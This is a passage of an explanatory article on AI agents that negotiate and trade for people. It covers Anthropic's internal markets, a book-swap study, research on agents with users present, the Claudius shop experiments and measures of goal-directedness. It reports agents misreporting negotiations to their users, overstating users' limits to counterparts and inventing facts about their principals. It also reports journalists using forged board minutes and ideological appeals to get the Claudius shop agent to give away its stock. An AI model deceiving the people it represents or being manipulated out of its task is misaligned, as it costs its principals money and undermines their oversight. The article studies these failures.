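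Anthropic ran three other markets at the same time with the same people and goods. Two of the four markets used only Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's leading model. In the other two, Anthropic randomly assigned each person's agent either Opus or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Employees learned which market was real, and how the markets differed, only after answering a survey.

The table shows what having Opus instead of Haiku changed. Anthropic gives p-values, and the 95 percent intervals here are approximate conversions from them.

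| Effect of having Opus | Estimate | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per person in one market | +2.1 | +0.8 to +3.3 |
| Chance that a listed item sells | +6.6 points | −0.2 to +13.5 points |
| Selling price, 44 items that each model sold once | +$3.64 | +$0.90 to +$6.40 |
| Selling price, all 782 deals | +$2.68 | +$0.30 to +$5.10 |
| Price paid as buyer, all 782 deals | −$2.45 | −$4.40 to −$0.50 |

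The average item sold for about $20, so a stronger agent was worth roughly 12 or 13 percent of the price, whether it was buying or selling. One buyer paid the same seller $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

Anthropic cautions that these estimates may overstate the advantage, because Opus may have found better opportunities. That matters for measuring haggling skill, but finding an eager buyer is also part of an agent's job.

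Two extra deals is a large difference, since the average person made between five and six deals per market. But there is little sign that Opus increased the total number of deals. The real market, in which everyone had Opus, produced 186 deals, while the other three averaged 199. People with Opus may have made deals that people with Haiku would otherwise have made. Their price advantage certainly came at the expense of the people they traded with.

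### What the principals noticed

Anthropic concludes from ratings and rankings that people with the weaker agent did not seem to notice their disadvantage. On a scale where 4 meant a deal was fair and the ends meant it was unfair to one side or the other, Opus's deals averaged 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. People rated their satisfaction with Opus's deals 0.2 points higher on a seven-point scale, a difference that chance could easily explain.

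Employees also ranked their results from the four markets. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 (61 percent) preferred the Opus result and 11 the Haiku result. The 95 percent confidence interval for the Opus share is roughly 42 to 76 percent, which is consistent with no preference but also with three in four people preferring what the stronger agent got them. The sample is therefore too small to show that people with the weaker agent did not notice their disadvantage.

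People might also have noticed the prices but cared more about the goods. Someone whose Haiku agent found them a bicycle they wanted could reasonably prefer that to Opus selling their lamp for $3 more. These employees could compare four outcomes side by side, but a customer of a real trading agent would see only one, which would make a gap of two or three dollars per item even harder to spot.

### Hard bargaining on request

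Some employees asked for tough bargaining, including one who told his agent to "negotiate hard and lowball at first". Items from such sellers sold for about $6 more, but their asking prices were also about $26 higher. After accounting for that, Anthropic found no significant effect on selling prices or the chance of a sale. Buyers who wanted a tough agent paid an estimated $0.56 more than others.

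Anthropic infers that the choice of model mattered much more than the instructions, but the data can't support that comparison for buyers. The interval around the $0.56 runs from a saving of about $3.30 to an extra cost of about $4.50, so it includes a saving as large as the one from having Opus. Employees also chose their own instructions, and those who asked for toughness may have wanted to buy different things from the rest. Anthropic itself cites a 2025 study by Imas, Lee and Misra that found that people's prompting strategies do affect how their agents perform.

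The published estimates compare employees who asked for aggression with everyone else, so they contain no separate result for those who asked for gentleness. Price would also be a poor measure of success for employees who wanted a gentle agent. One wanted his coworkers to think of him as nice and "not a haggler", so an agent that got another $3 from a colleague would have served him worse, although it would have scored better in the table.

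The agents did follow instructions about style. One employee asked for an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, and Opus played that character while haggling over the folding bike, even describing himself wiping tears from his eyes.

The agents made more serious mistakes about facts that nobody had given them. One bought its principal a snowboard identical to one he already owned, having evidently inferred his taste correctly without knowing that he had it. Another agent, arranging for its principal to spend a day with a colleague's dog, apologized for a late reply, saying it had been busy moving into a new place. Anthropic suspects that Claude was playing a person chatting online. Cicero's story about being on the phone with its girlfriend probably had the same origin, but Cicero spoke only for itself, while an agent that invents a house move makes a false statement about the life of the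 person it represents.

### Trading well for the wrong books

Nobody could tell from the snowboard purchase alone whether an agent was bad at trading or badly informed. Anthropic designed a follow-up, *Project Swap* (September 2026), to measure how well agents knew the people they represented. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and chatted with Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read. Their agents then traded the books on an open floor. Each participant also ranked ten books, and the researchers compared that ranking with the agent's ranking of the same books for that person.

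With both rankings, researchers can separate the two kinds of failure. Suppose an agent swaps a history of Rome for a thriller, but its principal ranks the history higher. If the agent believed the principal would prefer the thriller, it traded competently toward the wrong goal. If the agent also ranked the history higher, it made a bad trade.

The same reasoning applies to a whole market. In an invented example, someone who knew everybody's tastes could hand out books so that people rated theirs 9 out of 10 on average. If the books were handed out in the best way according to the agents' beliefs, the average would be 7, and the agents' actual trades bring it to 6.5. Missing knowledge therefore lowers the average rating by 2 points, and poor trading by another half point. Anthropic reports that its market fell short mostly because of what agents didn't know about the people they represented.

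The agents ranked 61 percent of book pairs in the same order as the people they represented. Ten books form 45 pairs, so an agent typically got 27 or 28 right, while guessing would get 22 or 23. Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for such a short chat. It is still much closer to guessing than to a perfect match, although many of the errors may involve books that a person likes about equally, where a mistake matters little.

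Knowing a person for longer might not completely solve the problem. *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (Gupta, 2026) reports on a study which found that "digital twins", AI systems that model particular individuals, did not yet reproduce those individuals' views.

The researchers then re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with other models and other instructions. The model again affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did. This is better evidence than the December market, because this time the researchers varied the instructions. A stronger model may still not be the best remedy for disappointing trades. If most of the loss comes from agents not knowing what their principals want, a better negotiator may win books that its principal doesn't particularly want. Asking a few more questions in the interview might help more, unless the stronger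 model can also infer more from the same answers.

### Agents that can ask their principal

In both markets the principal was unavailable once trading began. In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested what changes when the principal stays available. They used eight language models and seven bargaining games, including the books, hats and balls game from Facebook's 2017 experiment. Each combination of game and model ran 100 times with a principal available and 100 times without one, for a total of 11,200 runs.

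An agent without a user got the person's preferences from its instructions and bargained alone. In the other runs, the agent had to ask a user for them in a private chat. This user was always a language model, GPT-5.6 Terra. The agent could ask more questions during the negotiation, and it needed the user's consent to close a deal. The user couldn't see the two agents' messages to each other. The agent on the other side never had a user.

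The researchers also tested less involved users. A passive user answered every question with a fixed line such as "I'll leave it to you". Another kind talked normally at first and then became passive. In the table, misconduct means that an agent did at least one thing on the researchers' list, such as giving false information or inventing a deadline.

| User | Change in payout | Runs with misconduct toward the user | Runs with misconduct toward the other side |
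|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | not possible | 2.6% |
| Passive | −0.3% | 8.6% | 3.7% |
| Active at the start only | +7.0% | 8.8% | 4.1% |
| Active throughout | +13.7% | 14.3% | 5.5% |

An active user raised the agent's payout by 13.7 percent on average. The gain was largest in two games about a single sum of money, at 36 percent when haggling over one price and 26 percent when splitting $100. In those games, the advantage might shrink or disappear if both sides had an active user. In Facebook's item game, where both sides can gain from a good trade, an active user made no detectable difference.

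Some of the gain probably came from GPT-5.6 Terra, which played the user and could advise the agent as well as inform it. Claude Haiku 4.5, a weaker model, gained the most, 19 percent. But agents running on Terra itself still gained about 10 percent, so a stronger model's advice can't explain all of the gain. Claude Sonnet 5 gained only 1.7 percent, which could be chance.

Agents with a user held out longer than those without, making an average of 5.0 offers instead of 2.9. They also sometimes misstated what their users wanted. In one run, the user described a figure as "a strong target, not a hard minimum", but the agent told the other side it was non-negotiable. Pan and colleagues found this kind of exaggeration in 17 percent of runs with a user and 3 percent without. It was only weakly related to better payouts, though a human negotiator might use it as a tactic.

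#### False reports to the user

In about 13 percent of runs with an active user, the agent misreported the negotiation to its user. One agent urged its user to accept a price, claiming that the seller would go no lower, although the seller had never said that. Another told a passive user that it would make a counteroffer, accepted the other side's proposal instead, and then blamed "the system".

An agent without a user has nobody to mislead in this way, so the rise from zero was partly built into the comparison. The increase in misconduct toward the other side is better evidence that a user changes how an agent behaves. Longer negotiations explain about a third of that increase.

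The average also combines very different rates across models. Haiku 4.5 misbehaved toward its user in 50 percent of runs, Sonnet 5 in 16 percent and GPT-5.6 Terra in 1.6 percent. Without Haiku, the average falls from 14 to about 9 percent. Another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, identified the misconduct, and OpenAI's two models in the test had the lowest rates. They may be more honest, but a judge may also be more lenient toward models that write as it does.

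Misconduct had almost no correlation with payout, which suggests that the agents weren't lying in order to get better deals. It also means that users can't detect misconduct from the payout alone. A user who receives $52 would have to read the conversation between the agents to learn that their own agent misdescribed an earlier offer.

Requiring the user's consent is a weak safeguard if the user knows only what the agent reports. Even experts who can inspect an agent's work tend to accept its preferences. In Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), 50 professional analysts did a statistical analysis with a Claude coding agent. In 86 percent of cases, they chose the option that the researchers had randomly assigned the agent to favor. Such choices often have more than one reasonable answer, so following the agent wasn't necessarily a mistake. But the analysts' decisions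 evidently depended heavily on a preference that came from neither them nor the evidence.

### Customers who set out to empty the shop

The volunteers in the two markets had no reason to sabotage one another's agents. Shopkeeping experiments show what can happen when customers do.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the first shop, which Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran with the AI safety company Andon Labs for about a month in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a small refrigerator with some baskets and a tablet for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, had to keep it stocked, set prices and avoid bankruptcy.

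Claudius lost a few hundred dollars, and it made some of its mistakes without being tricked by a customer. It passed up an offer of $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost about $15 online. It also invented details about the business, and at one point it said it would show up in person wearing a blazer and a red tie.

For the next phase, Anthropic moved Claudius to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, rewrote its instructions and gave it new tools. The shop became more successful, and Claudius got much better at dealing with customers who acted in good faith. The developers had not trained a model specifically for shopkeeping or added defenses against what might go wrong, including manipulation.

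Claudius also ran a shop in the newsroom of The Wall Street Journal, which reported on the experiment in December 2025. According to PYMNTS's summary, *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026), nearly 70 journalists dealt with Claudius on a chat channel and twice got it to cut every price to zero. The first time, they persuaded it to embrace its "communist roots". The second time, they showed it forged board minutes suspending the authority of its supervisor, another AI agent. Claudius also approved buying a PlayStation 5, bottles of wine and a live fish, gave them all away, and ended more than $1,000 in the red.

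The journalists used both tricks to change what Claudius took its task to be. The communist argument gave it a different purpose, and the forged minutes gave it false information about who was in charge. A buyer who haggles, by contrast, accepts that the seller wants a high price and tries to find out how low the seller will go. An agent can be very good at holding a price and still be vulnerable to tricks like these, because once they succeed it is no longer trying to hold the price. A human shop assistant might also believe forged minutes, but would probably ask the boss before giving away a games console.

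The newsroom had almost the same number of people as the December market, where partners were cooperative and a weaker agent cost its principal two or three dollars on a typical item. In the newsroom, customers tried to break the shop, and the agent gave away its stock. The tasks were different, so comparing them doesn't measure the effect of hostility exactly. But an average from cooperative sessions can't predict losses from attacks, because those sessions contain none.

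Even rare attacks can outweigh many good sales. Suppose a shop earns $2 from each honest customer and loses $500 whenever someone talks it out of a console. If q is the share of customers who succeed, the average result per customer is

(1 − q) × $2 − q × $500

The shop breaks even when one customer in 251 is an attacker (q = 2/502). A test with 100 honest customers would show only a steady profit. The share of attackers also won't stay constant, since a trick that works once can spread. In the newsroom, a single successful argument cut prices for everybody.

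Agents show a similar weakness in simulated markets. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Microsoft Research's open-source simulation of AI agents buying and selling for their users, leading models could achieve good results under ideal conditions. They did worse in larger markets, where problems included manipulation and a bias toward fast responses. Anthropic acknowledges that its December market wasn't especially competitive or adversarial, and says the risks in real markets include hidden instructions that trick an agent into unwanted actions.

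Limits enforced outside the agent can contain such losses more reliably than bargaining skill. An agent with a $100 budget can't spend $1,000, however persuasive its partner is. A shop could also require a person's approval before its agent sells below cost or buys a console. This rule would rarely inconvenience honest customers, who seldom need an exception, and it would still work after someone had convinced the agent that the prices should be zero.

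## Tests that separate pursuing a goal from getting a good deal

An agent running a shop may earn a profit because its customers are generous or because a fixed habit happens to suit the shop. To find out whether the agent is pursuing the profit, researchers have to change the situation and check whether its behavior changes too.

### An even split and a payoff maximizer

Suppose a bot and a partner have to divide ten apples and ten pears. Each fruit is worth 1 point to either of them, both get nothing without a deal, and the partner refuses any deal that gives it fewer than 10 points. One bot always proposes half the apples and half the pears. Another proposes whatever earns it the most points and is good at working out what the partner will accept. Both score 10, possibly with the same offer. The table shows their scores when one condition changes at a time.

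| What changes | Even-split bot | Payoff maximizer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 10 |
| Apples are worth 2 points to the bot, pears nothing | 10 | 20 |
| The bot's fallback value rises to 12 | 10 | 12, without a deal |
| The partner accepts anything worth at least 4 points | 10 | 16 |
| The partner insists on 12 points | 0 | 8 |

With the new values, the maximizer takes all the apples and leaves the pears, which the partner likes as much as apples. With the better fallback, the maximizer walks away, while the even-split bot accepts a deal worth 2 points less to it than no deal. Some changes would not distinguish the two bots. For example, if every fruit became worth 2 points to the bot, both would score 20.

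The even-split bot isn't pursuing fairness either. When only apples earn the bot points, it still proposes taking five apples and five pears. A bot trying to raise the lower of the two scores would take seven apples and no pears, which would give it 14 points and its partner 13.

A low score in these tests is harder to interpret. A maximizer that fails to notice that its partner is lenient will also settle for 10 points, so it may seem to be acting out of habit when it only lacks skill.

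### How well a goal predicts behavior

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that people are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps them predict its behavior. A utility function gives every outcome a value, such as the points a deal brings. By their definition, a system is goal-directed toward a utility function to the extent that its choices are well predicted by assuming that it optimizes that function. In simplified form:

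goal-directedness = max over β of E[ Σ ( log p(d | x, β) − log(1/n) ) ]

- d is a choice the system makes, x is the information it has at that point, and n is the number of options.
- p(d | x, β) is the predicted probability of that choice. For a single decision, it is proportional to exp(β × expected utility), so options with a higher expected utility are more likely.
- β sets how consistently the imagined optimizer picks the better option. At 0 it chooses at random, and at very high values it almost always chooses the best. Taking the maximum over β means using the value that predicts the system best, so a clumsy system can still count as somewhat goal-directed.
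- log(1/n) is the accuracy of a random guess, which the formula subtracts.
- Σ adds up all the decisions, and E averages over what the system actually does.

A simple example is a bot that can only accept or refuse offers, half of them 1 point better than its fallback and half 1 point worse. If it makes the better choice 80 percent of the time, it scores 0.19 per decision. If it always does, it scores 0.69, the maximum for two options. MacDermott and colleagues get the same two figures for a mouse that may or may not head toward cheese. A bot that accepts everything scores 0, because the goal predicts its choices no better than guessing. But the same bot would score 0.69 if researchers tested it only with good offers, so a test needs to include some offers that the bot should refuse.

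The score measures how well the goal predicts a bot's behavior, not whether the bot succeeds. A bot that always made the wrong choice would also get 0.69, because its choices would be just as predictable. An easy task lowers the score even for an optimal system. When MacDermott and colleagues had a program cross a small grid, its score fell as they widened the goal from one square to as many as four, because more routes would have succeeded. Likewise, a high price from a buyer who accepts almost anything is weak evidence that the seller was pursuing a high price.

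To use this measure on a negotiation, researchers would have to define the goal by the terms of the deal, not the bot's words. Any system that always gives the same reply in the same situation is fully goal-directed toward producing its own text, so a score based on words would be uninformative. Researchers would also have to try other strategies against the same partner, because recorded conversations don't show how the partner would have answered different offers. Even then, the calculation may be unmanageable when each message could be any of countless sentences.

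### How much of its ability a model uses

A bot that can't add up its points will choose almost at random between two packages, so it will score low on that measure even if it always tries to pick the better one. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, correct for ability:

goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) / (score with full use of its abilities − random score)

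If random play earns 2 points and a model earns 5 when it should have earned 8 given its abilities, its goal-directedness is (5 − 2)/(8 − 2), or 0.5. A weak model can therefore score 1 if it earns as much as its abilities allow.

The researchers tested eight models in March and April 2025 on four tasks with three to five simulated blocks:

- build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, after measuring their heights with an imprecise tool
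- work out how to divide blocks of known height into two towers that are as equal as possible
- build those two towers, while the simulation randomly changes one action in five and sometimes inserts irrelevant text
- do all of this without knowing the heights in advance

They also tested each skill separately, for example by having a model only estimate the height of one block. To predict a model's score on the tall tower, they added a random error to each block's height, of the size the model had made in that test, picked the two blocks that then looked tallest, and averaged the results over 10,000 repetitions.

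Most models fell short of what their abilities predicted, especially when they had to gather information. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that it should probably measure again, but went ahead with a poor tower. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full abilities. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped but did not close the gap.

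These models are now old, and their training may have given them competing aims, such as keeping answers short. The method also assumes that a model tries harder on a small task than on a large one. The researchers' results support this assumption, although a model could try harder on the larger task.

For a negotiation, researchers would separately measure how well a model values a package, estimates its partner's limit and picks the best of several offers. GPT-4.1, which rarely added up its own points correctly in the PieArena tests, could then be highly goal-directed and still get bad deals. Predicting the best result it could get would also require knowing how the partner would respond to every offer. With human partners, researchers would have to use a model of how people respond, and errors in that model would distort the score.

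### A partner with known rules

A programmed partner avoids this difficulty. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, built one for TERMS-Bench, a test in which a language model haggles over a single price as buyer or seller. The partner has a hidden price limit, a level of urgency and a stance, which is conciliatory, neutral or aggressive. In simplified form, it sets its next price like this:

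new price = old price − λ × (old price − its limit) + random error

λ is the share of the remaining distance that the partner gives up. It rises with urgency and falls when the model has just made a large concession. GPT-5.2 puts the partner's offers into words but can't alter them.

Each of 13 models played 1,800 sessions. A deal was possible in two thirds of them, and in half of those the partner was in more of a hurry. In the remaining third, no price suited both sides. The six types of partner differed in how strongly they reacted to the model's concessions and in whether their messages revealed their stance. One type changed its prices erratically, and another bargained harshly and put pressure on the model. For comparison, three fixed rules conceded 1, 10 or 30 percent of the distance to their own limit with every offer.

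The table covers the sessions in which a deal was possible.

| Negotiator | Share of surplus overall | Agreement rate | Share in agreed deals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.4% | 99.3% | 69.9% |
| GLM-5.1 | 68.6% | 95.1% | 72.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 60.6% | 99.2% | 61.1% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 52.2% | 99.9% | 52.3% |
| Fixed rule, 30 percent | 38.7% | 99.9% | 38.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 18.9% | 52.2% | 36.3% |

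The 30 percent rule, which does not depend on what the partner does, reached as many deals as the best models and earned twice as much as GPT-4o-mini. Most models clearly beat it, so steady conceding alone can't explain their results.

Sessions in which no price fell within both sides' limits were a weak test of goal pursuit. Only one model, Qwen3.6-Plus, ever agreed to a deal in them, in about 1 session of 600. But the fixed rules also avoided every such deal, because neither they nor the partner ever go past their own limits. GLM-5.1 avoided bad deals in these sessions even though it sometimes offered prices beyond its own limit, presumably because those prices still didn't reach the partner's limit.

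A hurried partner has the same kind of price limit as an unhurried one, so a payoff maximizer should use the time pressure to hold out for more. The overall scores combine sessions with hurried and unhurried partners, so they don't show how much each model gained from the partner's hurry.

The models failed most clearly when their partners' wording changed. Zhang and colleagues compared partners that followed the same price rules but differed in whether their messages revealed their stance. All 13 models earned less from the more revealing partners, by 0.9 to 6.3 percentage points of the surplus. A negotiator pursuing only its payoff could have ignored the messages and done no worse with these partners than with the others. The researchers suggest that friendly messages led models to concede too much.

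The researchers also gave models information that they normally had to infer. Claude Opus 4.7 closed 1 percent of its gap to a near-optimal strategy when it was told the exact probabilities of its partner's hidden traits, and all of the gap when it was told the actual traits. Evidently it could exploit a partner's limit that it knew, but handled uncertainty badly. GPT-4o-mini hardly improved even when it knew the partner's limit, so missing information doesn't explain its poor results.

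The models ranked in much the same order when the researchers switched to prices from a catalog of 831 Amazon products. That order might not hold with people, who responded to Facebook's bots very differently than the simulated partners did in 2017.

### Holding out when delay is costly

Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, tested nine models in 9,840 negotiations between a buyer and a seller of goods. Only the buyer knew whether demand would be high or low, and the two had to agree on a quantity and a total payment within ten rounds. Each round of delay reduced the deal's value to each side by a percentage stated in the instructions.

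Liang and Xu compared the results with a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which each side draws correct conclusions from the other's offers and neither could gain by changing its strategy. In equilibrium, the two sides settle after 1.25 rounds on average, while the models took almost 3.

| Models | Rounds | Joint surplus before delay costs | Joint surplus after delay costs | Deals at a loss for one side |
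|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship | 3.25 | 98.9% | 65.3% | 0.0% |
| Mid-tier | 2.93 | 96.4% | 68.0% | 0.6% |
| Baseline | 2.75 | 91.0% | 65.4% | 19.2% |
| Equilibrium | 1.25 | 100% | 96.4% | – |

The flagship models created more value than the baseline ones before delay costs were deducted, but did no better afterward because they spent longer searching for a good deal. Liang and Xu's conclusion that more capable models create more value therefore holds only before those costs. They treat the costs as a stress test, since a round between two language models takes seconds, but a company whose staff must approve every offer could face real delay costs.

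The models settled sooner when they were told that delay would shrink a deal's value faster. Negotiations lasted 3.39 rounds on average when both sides kept 90 percent of the value per round, and 2.63 when the buyer kept only 40 percent. A goal-directed negotiator would also settle sooner, but the change is small given that a deal in round 3 is worth only 16 percent as much to that buyer as the same deal in round 1.

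The same model usually played both sides, so a slow negotiation doesn't show which side was at fault. The loss-making deals are easier to judge because both sides had instructions to refuse them.

### Equal outcomes from different bids

In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) designed a trade in which an even split is a poor deal. Two agents divide 100 units each of goods A and B. One values A at 2 points per unit and B at 1, and the other values A at 1 and B at 2. If each takes the good it prefers, they earn 400 points together. Splitting both goods evenly earns 300, or 75 percent of the maximum.

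Without a prescribed procedure, two Llama models from Meta averaged joint scores of 75 and 76 percent in agreed deals. These scores fit the even splitting that the researchers had expected, but can't establish it on their own. With these values, splitting evenly, giving one agent everything, and dividing the goods at random all earn 300 points, the last on average. Requiring formal offers raised the average to 83.5 percent for Llama 4 Scout and left the smaller Llama 3.1 8B at 75.8 percent.

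The researchers also ran an auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Under this rule, a bidder can do no better than to bid what the item is worth to them. The three bidders valued the item at, for example, 40, 65 and 90. With both models, the bidder with the highest value won all 30 auctions. Llama 4 Scout bid 90 every time, while Llama 3.1 8B bid 90 once, and its bids ranged from 75 to 100.

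The bot's errors cost nothing because any bid above 65 wins at about the same price. But against a rival bidding 80, a bid of 75 would lose the item and miss a gain of 10, and against a rival bidding 95, a bid of 100 would win at a loss of 5.

Scout's perfect bids don't prove that it was pursuing a payoff either, since a bot that repeated the 90 in its instructions would have bid the same. Researchers could check by making the winner pay its own bid. A payoff maximizer would then bid less than 90, while a bot that repeats the number would still bid 90.

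### Prices that ignored the circumstances

*LLM Rationalis?* describes how small OpenAI models changed their offers during talks over a house. The seller would accept no less than $225,000 and the buyer could pay no more than $235,000. The researchers fitted a curve to each side's offers:

offer at turn x = d + b × tanh(a × x − c)

The tanh function rises from −1 to 1 in an S shape, so b is half the total movement, a sets its speed, c sets its timing, and d is the middle of the range. The paper wrongly treats d as the opening offer. For human negotiators, d was $230,500 for buyers and $229,500 for sellers, and buyers don't normally open above sellers.

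The settlement prices are more informative. In six variations, the researchers described one or both sides as having good alternatives and plenty of time, or as desperate. GPT-4o-mini, playing both sides, settled at a median of $225,000 in all six, and GPT-4.1-nano settled between $233,800 and $235,000. Their prices were almost opposite, but neither model responded much to which side had the advantage. As a buyer, o4-mini conceded fastest when it had the stronger position.

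This resembles the even-split bot, but a model that kept aiming for $225,000 may partly have been following instructions. The published prompts give strong and weak buyers the same $225,000 target and the same price limits. The paper also concludes that better models don't negotiate better, but it tested only four small models from 2024 and 2025, which isn't enough to establish that. One of them, GPT-4o-mini, is by far the weakest model in TERMS-Bench.

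### Reliability

A reliable negotiator gets consistent results, with no very bad ones, as its goals and partners change. To measure this, researchers can score the result for each combination of goal and partner as a share of the best achievable result, then report the lowest score and the spread along with the average. A bot that scores 68, 70 and 72 percent with three partners has the same average as one that scores 95, 90 and 25 percent, but it is the safer choice when the partner is unknown.

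In TERMS-Bench, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.20 earned almost the same average share of the surplus, 60.6 and 60.1 percent. Zhang and colleagues then linked negotiations into longer sessions in which a merchant had to cover its running costs. GPT-5.5 survived every session, while Grok went bankrupt in one of four. Four sessions are too few to estimate how often Grok would go bankrupt, but the bankruptcy could not have been predicted from the average shares.

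Results can also depend heavily on a model's role and partner. In Liang and Xu's negotiations between flagship models from different companies, Gemini 3 Pro took 67 percent of the surplus as a buyer and 48 percent as a seller. Qwen3-Max kept only 27 percent as a seller, although Qwen buyers did very well against Qwen sellers.

Albayaydh and Zhao tried to improve reliability with software that checked each message against the rules before delivering it. In the two-good trade, this nearly halved the standard deviation of Llama 3.1 8B's results, from 15.2 to 8.3 percentage points. They report that the effect also appeared with Llama 4 Scout, but with 30 trials per condition, that model's drop from 6.6 to 5.8 points could easily be chance.

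### Whether the goal is in the system

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a score measures only how well a chosen formal model fits a system. One of their reasons is that goals can be more or less specific. A tennis player may want to win or to win by a certain margin, and a bot that sells a piano for $760 may have been seeking the highest price or any price above $700.

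Another reason is that standard measures assume a single agent in surroundings that don't respond strategically, whereas a negotiator faces someone who does. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine two mice competing for cheese. If one moves away from the cheese, the other can't tell whether its rival is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, so it must reason about what the rival is thinking about it. A seller faces the same problem when a buyer walks out of the shop. Calculating each side's best strategy quickly becomes impossible as the number of options grows.

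The result does depend on the researcher's choices, and MacDermott and colleagues accept much of this objection. They advise treating a score as the evidence that particular variables provide, and warn that a low score may only mean that nobody measured the right thing. But a description that depends on such choices can still be wrong. If the even-split bot were a payoff maximizer, it would refuse 10 points when its fallback is 12, but it accepts. TERMS-Bench also avoids the problem of the two mice because its partner follows fixed rules and doesn't reason about the model, though this makes the test less realistic.

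*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, by having it walk through mazes to a goal square. Rotating or mirroring a maze, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference to its performance, so it hadn't just learned to favor certain directions. But a useless key did distract the model. It picked up the key in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its mistaken moves were toward the key.

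The researchers then trained small programs to read the model's internal activity. These recovered a rough map showing the model's position and the goal, along with several planned steps, and the model's moves broadly matched them. This evidence for a goal doesn't rest on behavior alone, but it is incomplete because information can be present in a network without affecting what the network does. A comparable study of a bargaining bot could look for an internal estimate of the partner's limit, alter it, and see whether the next offer changes to match.
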